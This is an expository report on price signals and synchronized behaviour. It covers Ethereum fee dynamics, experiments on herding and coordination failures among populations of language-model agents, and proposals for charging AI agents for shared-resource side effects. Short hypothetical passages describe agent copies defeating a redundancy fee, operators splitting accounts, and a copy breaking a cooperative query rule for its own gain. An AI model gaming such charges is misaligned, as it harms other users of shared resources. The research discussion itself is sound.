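In 2026 the base fee was a small part of what users paid. The forum post *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter* reports that the network destroyed an average of 35 ether a day in January 2026, compared with 3,665 in early 2024, although transactions had roughly doubled. The simulation in *From 60M to 200M* starts with a base fee of about 0.085 gwei, while the average total price, including tips, was about 1 gwei in the three weeks of data behind it. A 12.5 per cent rise in the base fee would therefore raise an average user's price by about 1 per cent. Users have much less reason to react than in 2021, which should make oscillation less likely for now.

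The proof about averages also assumes enough demand to reach the target, and larger blocks make that demand less certain. The planned upgrade would raise the limit to 200 million gas and the target to 100 million. *From 60M to 200M* simulates the first day under twelve assumptions about demand. In nine, typical use settled near the target. In the other three, blocks stayed between 28 and 41 per cent full because users still had to pay tips, even though the base fee was almost zero.

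The simulation also produced a fee spike in the first few hours. The simulated users reacted to an average of prices over about 200 blocks, so demand stayed high while the fee climbed, and use later fell below the target. The peak was highest when users were least sensitive to price. The simulated elasticities were only 0.1 to 0.3, far below the 12.45 that Zhou and colleagues prefer. The lower figures come from daily data, which can miss short delays, because a person who waits a minute for a cheaper block may still send the same number of transactions that day. According to the report on the simulation, the spike should not be read as a forecast, since it results partly from assuming full demand from the first block.

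### Networks that affect one another

Many other networks have copied the rule, and some exchange transactions. A user may start a transfer on one network and finish it on another some blocks later. The second network's fee then adjusts to demand that users created at earlier prices. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, this delay reduced the range of safe step sizes by up to 84.8 per cent. Ethereum's step size, which is stable on a single network, produced swings in which about half of all blocks were full. These swings spread to connected networks with more cautious settings.

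Two networks in the Cosmos group already use steps above the simulated limits but have not shown such swings. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak demand, so the prediction remains untested on a busy network.

Polkadot, a group of networks, adjusts its fee in very small steps, which avoids the instability but leaves the fee almost fixed. Zhou and colleagues found that in the busiest tenth of blocks on a sampled day, the correlation between the base fee and the total price was 0.974 on Ethereum and 0.004 on Moonbeam, a Polkadot network. Moonbeam's users were competing through tips, as Ethereum's had done before 2021, so the small steps had made the base fee useless as a signal when space was scarce.

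More frequent blocks may let the fee adjust in smaller steps without responding more slowly. The network Base lists a change for 21 October 2026 on its test version that produces a block every 200 milliseconds and divides the step by ten, which keeps the fee's adjustment per second the same. Each correction is smaller, and its effect is visible sooner, in the next block. The benefit depends on users or their software also reacting within a fraction of a second, since late reactions make swings in the fee harder to damp.

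## Experiments on populations of language-model agents

A battery controller or a waiting Ethereum transaction reacts to a single number, so its owner can work out in advance when it will act. A language-model agent reacts to everything in its prompt, which may include a price, its owner's instructions and messages from other agents. Two agents with the same prompt can still act differently, because the model draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how similarly a population of these agents behaves.

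Experiments can test whether agents that cannot see one another make the same choice from the same information, as batteries do, or whether agents that can see one another copy each other. Most of the large experiments study copying, and the evidence on shared prices is mostly indirect.

### Copies that have to choose differently

A simple test gives several copies of one model the same scene and asks each to pick a target that no other copy picks. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), groups of copies failed every episode of this test at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Every copy picked the most obvious target and collided with the others, then they all revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Naming one copy "Leader" and another "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not specify which copy should take which target.

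A higher temperature separated the agents on some attempts. If two copies choose independently and each picks target i with probability pᵢ, they collide by picking the same target with probability Σpᵢ². With two targets, copies that each pick the obvious one 90 per cent of the time collide in 82 per cent of attempts and need between five and six attempts on average to separate. If both targets are equally attractive, they still collide half the time. Larger groups separate much less often. Ten agents choosing at random among ten targets all pick different ones about once in 2,800 attempts.

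The same similarity between agents is useful when they gain by matching each other's actions. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had pairs of copies play various simple games and found that they tended to choose the same action. This raised their joint payoff in games that reward agreement and lowered it in games that require different actions. Knowing that the other player is a copy does not help them choose different actions, and it can even push both towards the same rule of thumb. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that models were better than people at matching but worse at diverging.

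Copies can also share a resource well if each can take a moderate amount, though identical restraint doesn't help when each agent has to choose between going and staying away. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of equal agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini drew on a common pool for 12 rounds and never exhausted it, at any temperature tested. But when one GPT-4o-mini agent had the powers of a king, it took most of what was left and the pool ran out almost immediately.

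### Crowded roads and limited capacity

In a simulation described in *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two routes to work each day for 20 days. The travel time on the first route was 20 + 3f, where f is the number of agents using it. On the first day, the agents had no experience of either route, and all 40 took the first because it was faster when empty. Their travel time was 140, more than twice what it would have been on the empty second route.

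Only some of the agents then switched to the other route. The rest stayed out of habit, which had a damping effect. After six days, 15 agents were on the first route and 25 on the second, with a travel time of 65 on both, and these numbers remained stable. The shared information synchronized the agents at the start, but no lasting oscillation followed.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found less reassuring behaviour. In each of 43 runs, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource that had only one or two units available. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or staying away when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. The agents couldn't communicate, but they all saw a common signal, the total number of requests in recent rounds.

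Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8 per cent. Mori and Johnson compare these figures with agents that each make requests independently, with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Such agents would overload the resource 25.9 per cent of the time with three agents and one unit of capacity, and 31.25 per cent with four agents and two units. The difference between larger and smaller models is less certain because other settings also varied between runs.

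Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning about a shared history. The overload rate alone cannot establish this, because the scoring also gives independent agents an incentive to request too often. Suppose three agents share one unit and each requests it with probability p. A request succeeds if both others stay away, which has probability (1 − p)², and staying away succeeds if both others request the unit, which has probability p². These probabilities are equal when p is one half, which gives an overload rate of 50 per cent. With four agents and two units, the same calculation gives a p of about 0.65 and an overload rate of 57 per cent.

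The smaller models therefore did about as badly as independent agents pursuing their own score. Three independent agents would match even the larger models' rate if each made a request about 65 per cent of the time. A test for synchronization would have to compare how often the agents act together with how often each one acts.

### Twenty agents and one table of payouts

The closest experiment to a common price is Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*. It was preregistered, meaning that Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running it. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose a position from 0 to 15, and all of them read the same payouts. The reward at position k was

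g × (12 − |k − 12|)

so it rose from zero at position 0 to 12g at position 12. A separate bonus, γ, was available only at position 0. Agents also saw where their neighbours were and earned a little extra for joining them.

Qian wanted to test a theory in which agents stay spread out over the positions and shift gradually as the payments change. The test required the variance of the agents' positions to be at least 5.31, a quarter of what an even spread would give. The variance was below that in all 72 runs, and its median was zero. The agents nearly always gathered at one position, which depended on which payment was larger.

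| Bonus at position 0 | Reward at position 12 | Where the agents gathered in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | Exactly at 0 in every run |
| 6 | 8.4 | At or near 12 in seven runs, near 0 in one |
| 6 | 24 | Mostly at or near 12 |

An agent that maximizes its payout switches when γ exceeds 12g. Twenty such agents share the same threshold, so their combined response is a step, as with devices that all switch off at the same electricity price. In further runs, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 while the reward was 8.4 did not bring the agents to position 0, but cutting the reward to 2.4 moved every agent there in all eight runs. Qian treats this comparison as exploratory because the preregistered rule for judging it could not be applied to such uniform populations.

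The experiment does not separate responses to the shared table from copying, because the agents could see their neighbours and earned money by joining them. An agent that read only the table would usually have made much the same choice, so copying may not have been necessary. But in occasional runs a group settled on the less rewarding side, which suggests that neighbours mattered too.

Qian's earlier attempts with a much smaller model had the opposite result. In one, the agents stayed almost evenly spread whatever the payments were, apparently because they couldn't interpret the table. Agents spread out for this reason would avoid a synchronized response only because they weren't responding to the price at all.

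### Ways of restoring variety

Mori and Johnson varied the prompts, giving each agent one of six personalities, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian, but overloads were still frequent. They did not test whether identical prompts would have been worse, so the personalities may have helped somewhat. The failure of the "Leader" and "Follower" labels suggests that each agent needs explicit instructions about what to do differently. Telling one agent to take the left-hand target and another the right-hand one would solve that problem, but someone would have to assign the targets.

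Randomness in sampling has a limited effect on coordination. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* tested the lowest and highest temperatures that each model allows. At the lowest, copies agreed significantly more often. At the highest, they agreed less often, but not significantly so, and people were still better at diverging. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) gave the members of a group different temperatures, such as 0.2 and 1.0 in a pair, but this made little difference to how many rounds they needed to solve a coordination problem.

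The effect of temperature on word choice helps explain these results. A language model divides its score for each possible word by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If it picks one of two words 99 per cent of the time at temperature 1, it still picks that word 91 per cent of the time at temperature 2. All the copies have the same preferences, so when a preference is strong, most of them still make the same choice at the higher temperature.

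*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that diversity among models increased overloads when the resource was scarce. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose ten agents each make a request half the time. If they always act together, they overload any capacity below ten in half of all rounds. If they act independently, they overload a capacity of three in 83 per cent of rounds, but a capacity of seven in only 5 per cent.

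Variety among agents keeps total demand near its average, but does not prevent overload if that average is already too high. It makes the worst overloads rarer, because ten identical agents all act together and exceed a capacity of three by seven units each time. The experiment does not show how often two different models would make the same choice at the same price. Models from different developers might agree more often than expected if they were trained on similar text.

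Mori and Johnson recommend leaving the reasoning to the model and the final randomization to separate software. An agent could decide that a job should run tonight, and an ordinary program could then pick the starting minute at random, much as British car chargers do. The pick would not depend on the model's preferences, so copies of the agent would get independent starting times. Like the chargers' delay, this would lower the peak only if the starting times were spread over a period longer than the jobs last.

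### Copying a visible count

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Only some of them saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with 168,480 agents running on 13 models.

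Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For every model, one population of 1,440 agents did this without any information about the other agents. Another eight populations of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight more also saw these counts, but with the most popular songs listed first. Every population consisted of copies of one model, but each agent had its own description of age, background and musical taste.

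Without counts, each song was almost equally popular in any two halves of the population, because individual choices averaged out, as they do among independent households. With counts, populations of the same model choosing among the same songs ended up with different favourites. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models when popular songs came first and for 12 when the order was random.

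Hashemi and colleagues measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is a song's share of recommendations when agents see the counts and qᵢ is its share when they do not. The result is zero if the counts change nothing. A song whose share grows from 2 to 20 per cent adds 0.46. On average, the divergence was about nine times as large as in Music Lab when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first.

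People's choices also recovered better from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab populations that saw counts, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did. Among the agents, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. Each sequence had only 720 agents, so a slower recovery remains possible.

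These numbers allow only a rough comparison with people. Music Lab's participants listened to recordings and could sample as many songs as they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics and each had to pick exactly four songs. When Hashemi and colleagues let the agents examine 12 songs, the counts had less influence. The comparison between agents with and without counts is much more reliable, because the songs and the task were identical.

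Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce herding in the models tested. Copying depends on how strongly the counts influence an agent's preferences, and changing the randomness around those preferences does not necessarily weaken that influence. The varied personal descriptions did not prevent cascades either.

More capable models copied less. When popular songs came first, the correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. When agents share a signal without copying each other, however, greater capability may make them act more alike. In Qian's experiment, agents running a frontier model gathered at one position, while those running a small model scattered. Mori and Johnson's larger models caused more overloads. A possible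 explanation is that an agent that reads a payout table well has less need to follow the crowd, but its copies read the table equally well and reach the same answer. The experiments' tasks differ too much to confirm this.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Agents can copy one another gradually even when they respond to payouts in a sudden step. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on a small open model, mistral:7b. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had already done so. An agent that declined could reconsider whenever more of those accounts shared the post.

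Baumann and Starnini measured how a single agent responds before predicting the behaviour of a whole network. They told the model that m of the k accounts it followed had shared a post, and asked it 200 times for each combination of m and k whether it would share the post too. The probability of sharing usually rose smoothly with m, but the proportion m/k was not enough to predict it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

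These measurements predicted the cascades in the full simulation well, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach half the network. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the proportion of initial sharers needed ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent across the four posts. Predictions based only on the proportion of accounts sharing a post were wrong, and for three of the posts they underestimated how hard it was to start a large cascade.

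The method depends on conditions that a real deployment might not meet. The agents had no memory of earlier decisions, all used the same model, and saw only the post and the two numbers. They were also instructed to maximize engagement, which gave them a reason to share whatever was already popular. The results still show that testing one agent can reveal how a population will copy, provided the agent has the same information in the test as it will have in the population.

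### Mixed results among simulated traders

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated traders follow one another. Their 32 agents traded five American shares throughout 2024, and half had a prompt that gave them a tendency to follow the crowd. Every ten trading days, each agent learned how many others based their trades on price patterns and how many on company accounts, and could then switch between the two styles.

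Each time an agent switched styles, Li and colleagues calculated the share of agents already using its new style. If the prompt to follow the crowd worked, agents given it should have moved to more popular styles than the other agents did. The difference was statistically significant for only one of four models, Qwen-2.5-72B (p = 0.04). For GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek, the p-values were between 0.31 and 0.34.

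The Qwen result is weak evidence of herding. If the prompt had no effect on any model, at least one of the four tests would give a p-value below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time. The test could detect herding, since traders programmed with a conventional herding rule produced a clear result. But the test measures whether agents follow an instruction to herd, so it can't show how much they would herd without one.

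The simulation also does not show whether agents that use the same model crowd into the same trades. It used historical share prices, which the agents' orders could not change. In a real market, many agents buying the same share would push up its price, and the higher price might attract or deter more buyers.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies, 80 of which tested systems that turned their decisions into trades. It lists the effect of trades on prices among the main difficulties for such systems. Many agents that read the same news with the same model could plausibly crowd into the same trades, but testing one agent at a time on past prices cannot detect this. A suitable test would run many copies of an agent in one market and compare their orders with those of a varied group of agents.

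### A price on attention

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a price to reduce copying. The agents exchange messages before reaching a collective answer, but each can read only some of the messages. If the software that selects them strongly favours prominent agents, they all read the same one or two sources, and a confident mistake can spread through the group.

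Adding more agents doesn't solve this. If qᵢ is the weight of agent i's initial information in the final answer, the group is as accurate as

1 / Σ qᵢ²

independent agents with equal weights. For 24 agents with equal weights this is 24. If one agent has half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, it is only 3.8. Liu and colleagues prove that when a single pair of agents dominates and attention is narrow enough, the number stays at eight or below, however large the group is.

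The remedy gives each source a price, which starts at 1. After every round, the software multiplies the price by the total attention the source received, scaled to average 1 per source. It then divides the source's weight in each reader's selection by the new price. Suppose all 24 readers give half their attention to one source and divide the rest equally among the other 23. The popular source receives 12 units, so its price rises to 12. The others receive about 0.52 each, so their prices fall to about 0.52. All 24 sources then have equal weight. Real readers differ in whom they can hear from, so the prices usually need several rounds to settle.

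The main tests used copies of Qwen2.5-7B. In one, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and Liu and colleagues placed a confidently wrong agent at the centre of the network. With narrow attention, the group was right about 10 per cent of the time. As the prices adjusted over successive rounds, accuracy rose to 61 per cent. In the social deduction game Werewolf, with 16 agents, accuracy rose only from 5 to 18 per cent. Adjusting the prices fully in each round would have raised it to 24 per cent.

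Removing the misleading agent or letting every agent read more widely also prevented the collapse, which supports the explanation that narrow attention to one bad source caused it. The prices would presumably help less if the most prominent agent were usually right, because they reduce its influence regardless of its accuracy.

The price in this experiment only changes which messages the software shows the agents. They never see the price, pay it or decide how to respond to it, so it cannot cause the kind of synchronized response that a price can produce among batteries. A charge on the agents themselves would have to influence their decisions to have any effect.

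## Charging AI agents for their side effects

When an AI agent queries a public database, it may slow the database down for everyone else, while its own user bears only a tiny part of the delay. Pigou's remedy would be to charge that user for the delay to others. Researchers have proposed such charges for AI agents, but their papers report no trial on agents in everyday use. How a large population of near-identical agents would respond must therefore be inferred from arithmetic and from how batteries, cars and Ethereum users respond to prices.

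### Proposals for charges and agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the most direct proposal. Agents would trade with one another in a controlled market and pay extra for actions that use a disproportionate amount of computing power, fill shared resources with useless information or raise the risk of a wider failure.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a database that many agents search for relevant text. An agent that adds a lot of repetitive text makes everyone's searches less accurate and more expensive. The database would therefore charge more for a new entry the more closely it resembles existing ones. A text that is 95 per cent redundant would cost a lot to add, while a new and verifiable one would cost little. They acknowledge that duplication is sometimes useful, so each kind of problem would need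 its own estimate of what information is worth.

Identical agents could defeat this fee by accident. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent summarize the same news story and submit their summaries in the same second. If the database compares each summary only with entries it held before that second, all 1,000 look new and every agent pays the low fee. Pricing the entries one at a time would solve this, because every summary after the first would resemble one already in the database.

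The paper also considers a small tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on taxes meant to slow rapid financial trading. It would discourage agents from checking a service many times a second, but the paper warns that it is "not without risks or downsides". Another proposal is circuit breakers, automatic rules that raise transaction costs or restrict fast-moving agents when activity jumps. But a sudden surcharge would itself be a shared price signal. Agents that could wait would stop together and, if the surcharge ended for all of them at once, restart together, as heat pumps do after an expensive period.

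*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, treats side effects as "bads" that a society has to distribute, as it distributes goods. Its main tool is an auction in which every user's agent has the same budget. The paper warns that a market of fast agents could suffer a flash crash like the one in American shares on 6 May 2010. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes that day. Later studies concluded that automated trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

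*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also says that agents can destabilize a market if they follow similar strategies and react to the same signal. The danger could grow if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of agents. Possible remedies include pausing interactions, staggering model updates and limiting the number of interacting agents by methods "akin to congestion pricing". The paper mentions the pricing idea only in passing. As far as its authors knew, nobody had yet observed chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

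Governments are closer to taxing the resources AI companies use. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on electricity, carbon emissions and computation, as well as a "token tax" on the text AI companies generate and sell. Such taxes are the same for an agent that crowds a public server and one that does the same amount of computing in private. A rate that doesn't vary by hour also gives agents no reason to act at one particular moment.

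Some agents may already pay a congestion charge. An agent that sends transactions on Ethereum pays the same base fee as any other user, although nobody designed that fee for agents.

Many AI models use something like a price internally. In a "mixture of experts", software sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks, and it can overload the same few. One standard correction adjusts each sub-network's score according to its load. Liu and colleagues compare this adjustment to the prices in their own method for spreading attention. The adjustment can balance the load because the software assigns the work, so it may not work as well for agents that decide for themselves whether to pay.

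### Ten thousand copies and one server

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each have one query a minute to send to a public server, which slows down for everyone above 2,000 queries a minute. If an answer is worth 1 cent to every copy's user, all the copies will query at a charge of 0.99 cents and none will at 1.01 cents. At exactly 1 cent, querying and not querying are equally good, so the copies could split in any proportion, but none has a reason to choose the split that keeps the total to 2,000.

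If the value of an answer instead varies evenly between 0 and 2 cents, agents charged 1.6 cents per query send only the 2,000 most valuable queries. If the charge is slightly too low, at 1.5 cents, they send 2,500.

The copies could also choose at random whether to query. If each one independently queries with probability 0.2, the average load is 2,000 and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 40. The load then exceeds 2,000 in about half of all minutes, but exceeds 2,100 in fewer than one minute in a hundred. Lowering the probability to 0.188 reduces overloads to about one minute in a thousand and leaves 6 per cent of the capacity unused on average.

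Real copies would probably fall somewhere between identical and evenly varied. Their users have different tasks, so the value of an answer varies. But the same model estimates that value for every copy, and copies with similar instructions may arrive at similar estimates. In the experiment with 20 agents and one table of payouts, the agents nearly always gathered at one position.

### Smaller price steps

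Suppose that after every minute the server raises its charge by 0.01 cents for each 1,000 queries above 2,000, or lowers it by the same amount for each 1,000 below. If every answer is worth 1 cent and the charge starts at 0.99 cents, all 10,000 copies query. This is 8,000 too many, so the charge rises to 1.07 cents. Nobody queries, and the charge falls by 0.02 cents a minute until it reaches 0.99 and all the copies query again. The server is overloaded in one minute out of five and idle in the other four. Average use is 2,000 queries a minute, so the problem again doesn't show up in the average.

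Making the steps ten times smaller leaves this pattern unchanged. The charge swings between 0.999 and 1.007 instead of between 0.99 and 1.07, and the server still receives either 10,000 queries or none.

Small steps work when values vary, but the more alike the values are, the smaller the steps have to be. If values run from 0 to 2 cents, raising the charge by 0.01 cents removes 50 queries. If they run from 0.9 to 1.1 cents, it removes 500, so the safe step is ten times smaller. Smaller steps make the charge slower to adjust to real changes. If every answer suddenly becomes 1 cent more valuable, the best step for the varied copies corrects the charge after one minute. The best step for the similar copies takes seven minutes, and the server receives all 10,000 queries in each of six of those minutes.

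### Different groups and random delays

The server could divide the copies into five groups of 2,000 and take the groups in turn, each minute charging one group 0.5 cents and the other four 1.5 cents. Even if every answer is worth 1 cent, this produces exactly 2,000 queries a minute. But a copy with an urgent query may have to wait four minutes, and its operator could register it in all five groups under different names.

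*Virtual Agent Economies* discusses this kind of cheating, known as a Sybil attack, and suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. Some existing systems check a person's links to other verified people, while others scan the iris. Either check seems a lot to ask of someone who wants to query a public server, and many companies legitimately run more than one agent.

Random delays avoid the need for groups, but they help only with a temporary burst. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies has one query to send at nine o'clock. If each waits a random time of up to six minutes, the server receives about 1,667 queries a minute, with a standard deviation of 37, and is almost never overloaded. The average wait is three minutes. If every copy has a new query each minute, delays don't reduce the load, which stays at 10,000 queries a minute.

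The delays also have to be independent. Copies that start from the same saved state may seed their random-number generators with the same number and so all draw the same delay. An operator also gains by removing the delay from its own copies, so the server might have to assign the delays itself.

### Charging more for higher volumes

A charge that rises with an operator's own volume can produce a partial response even when all the answers have the same value. Suppose one company runs all 10,000 copies, each answer is worth 1 cent, and the company's nth query in a minute costs n/2,000 cents. The 2,000th query costs 1 cent, so the company stops there, having paid about 1,000 cents for answers worth 2,000. If the answers turn out to be worth 1.02 cents each, it sends 2,040 queries, whereas under a uniform charge of 1.01 cents it would send all 10,000.

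The company needs a central counter for this to work. If all the copies check the charge at the start of the minute, they each get the price of the first query and go ahead.

With ten companies running 1,000 copies each, the charge has to rise ten times as fast, to 1 cent at the 200th query. A company that splits its queries across ten accounts can then send all 1,000 without paying more than half a cent for any of them, which raises the total load to 2,800 queries. To prevent this, the server's operator has to know who owns each account. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. This would reduce privacy, and the charge would still be unfair in some cases, because a company serving 1,000 people through one account would pay more per query than a person running a single agent.

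### Bids and reservations

If the copies bid before each minute begins, the server can accept the highest 2,000 bids and break ties at random. The load is then exactly 2,000, even if every copy bids 1 cent and the server's operator doesn't know what the answers are worth. But each copy has to know in advance that it will need an answer, and something has to process 10,000 bids a minute. When everyone bids the same, the winners also pay the full value of their answers, so their users gain nothing. The money goes to the server's operator, so it isn't lost to society.

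Some winners may not use their places. Ohio addresses a similar problem in electricity by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on reserved capacity encourages predictable demand, whereas a tax on electricity use encourages companies to use less. A server operator who wanted both predictable demand and fewer queries would probably have to charge for both reservations and queries.

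Bids may also fail to settle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites work by Paes Leme and colleagues on automatic bidders in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In theory, each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it, but automatic bidders that keep adjusting their bids may never reach that amount.

Auctions with equal budgets would prevent rich users from buying all the places. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies receives one credit a minute and can save it. If the copies eventually spend all their credits, the 2,000 winners each minute pay an average of five credits each, so each copy gets an answer about once every five minutes. A lottery is needed only to break ties, such as the one at the start, when all the copies have the same savings. *Virtual Agent Economies* cautions that more capable agents may still bid more skilfully, and that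 people who do not use agents would have no say in such a market.

### A firm limit behind the price

The server can also refuse every query after the first 2,000 in a minute, just as Ethereum's blocks have a maximum size. This limit protects the server even if the charge is badly wrong. If the agents' values are identical, any charge below 1 cent raises money without reducing the load, which only the limit controls.

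Refusing a query also uses some capacity. If a refusal takes 1 per cent as much work as an answer, 8,000 refusals use as much capacity as 80 answers. If the refused copies all try again after exactly one minute, their 8,000 queries arrive together, so retries need random delays. Serving queries in order of arrival also favours operators with fast connections and those that send the same query several times.

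### When a limit does better than a charge

A server's operator, who usually has only a rough idea of what answers are worth, can either fix the charge and accept whatever load results, or fix the load. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard analysis of this choice. According to *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"* (2022), his model assumes that the regulator has incomplete information about costs and benefits, while producers know them fully.

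For the server, rank the queries from most to least valuable, and let v be the fall in value from one query to the next. Let h be the amount by which each additional query raises the harm done by the one after it. Suppose the operator underestimates all the values by u. Ideally, the number of queries would then be u/(v + h) higher than planned. With a fixed charge it is u/v higher, which is too many, and with a fixed limit it does not change. The loss in each case is (v + h)/2 times the square of the distance from the ideal number. If u is zero on average and has a standard deviation of σ, the fixed charge does better than the limit by an average of

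σ² × (v − h) / (2v²).

The limit is therefore better when harm rises more steeply than value falls, as with a server that works well up to 2,000 queries but fails at slightly more. A charge is usually better for a harm that grows slowly and steadily, such as the emissions from generating the server's electricity.

Similar agents are difficult to control with a charge. If their values are close together, v in the formula is small, and a small error in the charge causes a large change in the number of queries. The table compares the two methods for 10,000 copies when σ is 0.02 cents. Each query raises the harm from the next one by 0.00002 cents in the gentle case and by 0.001 cents in the steep case. Positive numbers mean the charge does better.

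| Values of answers | Harm rises | Charge compared with a limit that accepts the most valuable queries | Charge compared with a limit that accepts queries at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 cents | Gently | +0.9 cents a minute | +1,601 cents a minute |
| 0 to 2 cents | Steeply | −4 | +1,596 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 cents | Gently | 0 | +160 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 cents | Steeply | −490 | −330 |

Weitzman's comparison corresponds to the third column. A simple limit on a server admits queries regardless of their value, so the last column is often more realistic. When values vary widely, random selection wastes so much that the charge works better even if harm rises steeply. When values are close together, random selection wastes little, or nothing if they are identical, so even a crude limit works better than the charge if harm rises steeply.

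A server that uses both methods has to decide how high to set the charge. In an example with inefficient rationing, *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"* finds that the best price is higher than the one at which supply and demand are expected to meet. A server could likewise set its charge slightly high so that it rarely has to refuse anyone. This would be risky with near-identical copies, because a charge slightly too high might leave the server empty.

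### Permits that agents can trade or save

The operator could also issue 2,000 permits for each minute and let the copies trade them. The permits would go to the most valuable queries without the operator having to know which those are. Trading permits between minutes would work less well, because an idle server at 10:01 does not make up for an overloaded one at 10:00. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to tradable permits and finds that they are never the best method when the benefits of controlling each good are independent.

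Saved permits could also cause synchronization. If 10,000 copies each save one permit and a major news event makes them all use their permits in the same minute, the server receives 10,000 queries that its operator has already approved. Auction credits avoid this problem because they only buy a chance at one of the 2,000 places.

Saving permits may be more suitable for harms that build up over time, such as useless text in a shared database. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* favours it for pollutants that accumulate. But Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, uses a simple model in which firms learn their future costs two periods before the regulator does. In that model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always did better than permits that firms could save or borrow.

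### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

AI agents could easily meet the conditions that synchronize batteries. They can receive the same price at the same moment and react automatically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that a few similar models will run many agents, because the most advanced models are so expensive to create. But agents differ from batteries in ways that could make the problem better or worse.

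Better reasoning about what the others will do does not help an agent if every copy makes the same correction. If 10,000 copies all predict that the server will be crowded at ten o'clock and wait until five past, they crowd it at five past instead. Copies of one model also made the same correction when they had to pick different targets.

An agent might instead take into account that the others are reasoning in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an agent facing a near-copy of itself might cooperate because its own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. On the server, such an agent would look for the rule that works best if every copy follows it. If an overload makes all queries fail, the best rule is to query each minute with a probability of about 0.19. The agent would need to know how many copies there are and have a reliable source of random numbers.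 It would also have an incentive to break the rule, because a copy that always queries while the others follow the rule gets an answer almost every minute instead of about one minute in five. Nobody has shown that language-model agents would follow such a rule, and in the experiments, knowing that the other player was a copy did not help them act differently.

A company that runs many copies of an agent may limit their queries without being charged, because the queries slow one another down. Suppose one more query causes delays that cost all users 4 cents in total, and one company sends three-quarters of the traffic. The company's own users bear 3 cents of this, so the right charge is 1 cent. Charging the full 4 cents would make the company count part of the harm twice and leave the server underused. This assumes that the company cares about its users' delays and coordinates its copies. If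 each copy serves its own user without regard to the rest, the company's size does not affect the right charge.

A model update can change how every copy responds at once. Suppose the charge is 1.1 cents and each copy estimates that an answer is worth 1 cent, so none queries. If an update makes the model more thorough and raises the estimate to 1.2 cents, all 10,000 copies start querying at the same time, and past data would no longer predict how they respond to the charge. Updating 100 copies first would add only 100 queries and give the server's operator time to react, but staggering updates would also delay security fixes. Home batteries can receive software updates too, but these don't change their capacity or charging power.

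Agents can also avoid a charge by switching servers, whereas a household can't switch to another local grid. If one server becomes too expensive, all the copies of an agent may move to the next cheapest and overload that one instead. Faivre and Cen note a similar problem with taxes on data centres, which may lead companies to move their computing to places with lower rates.

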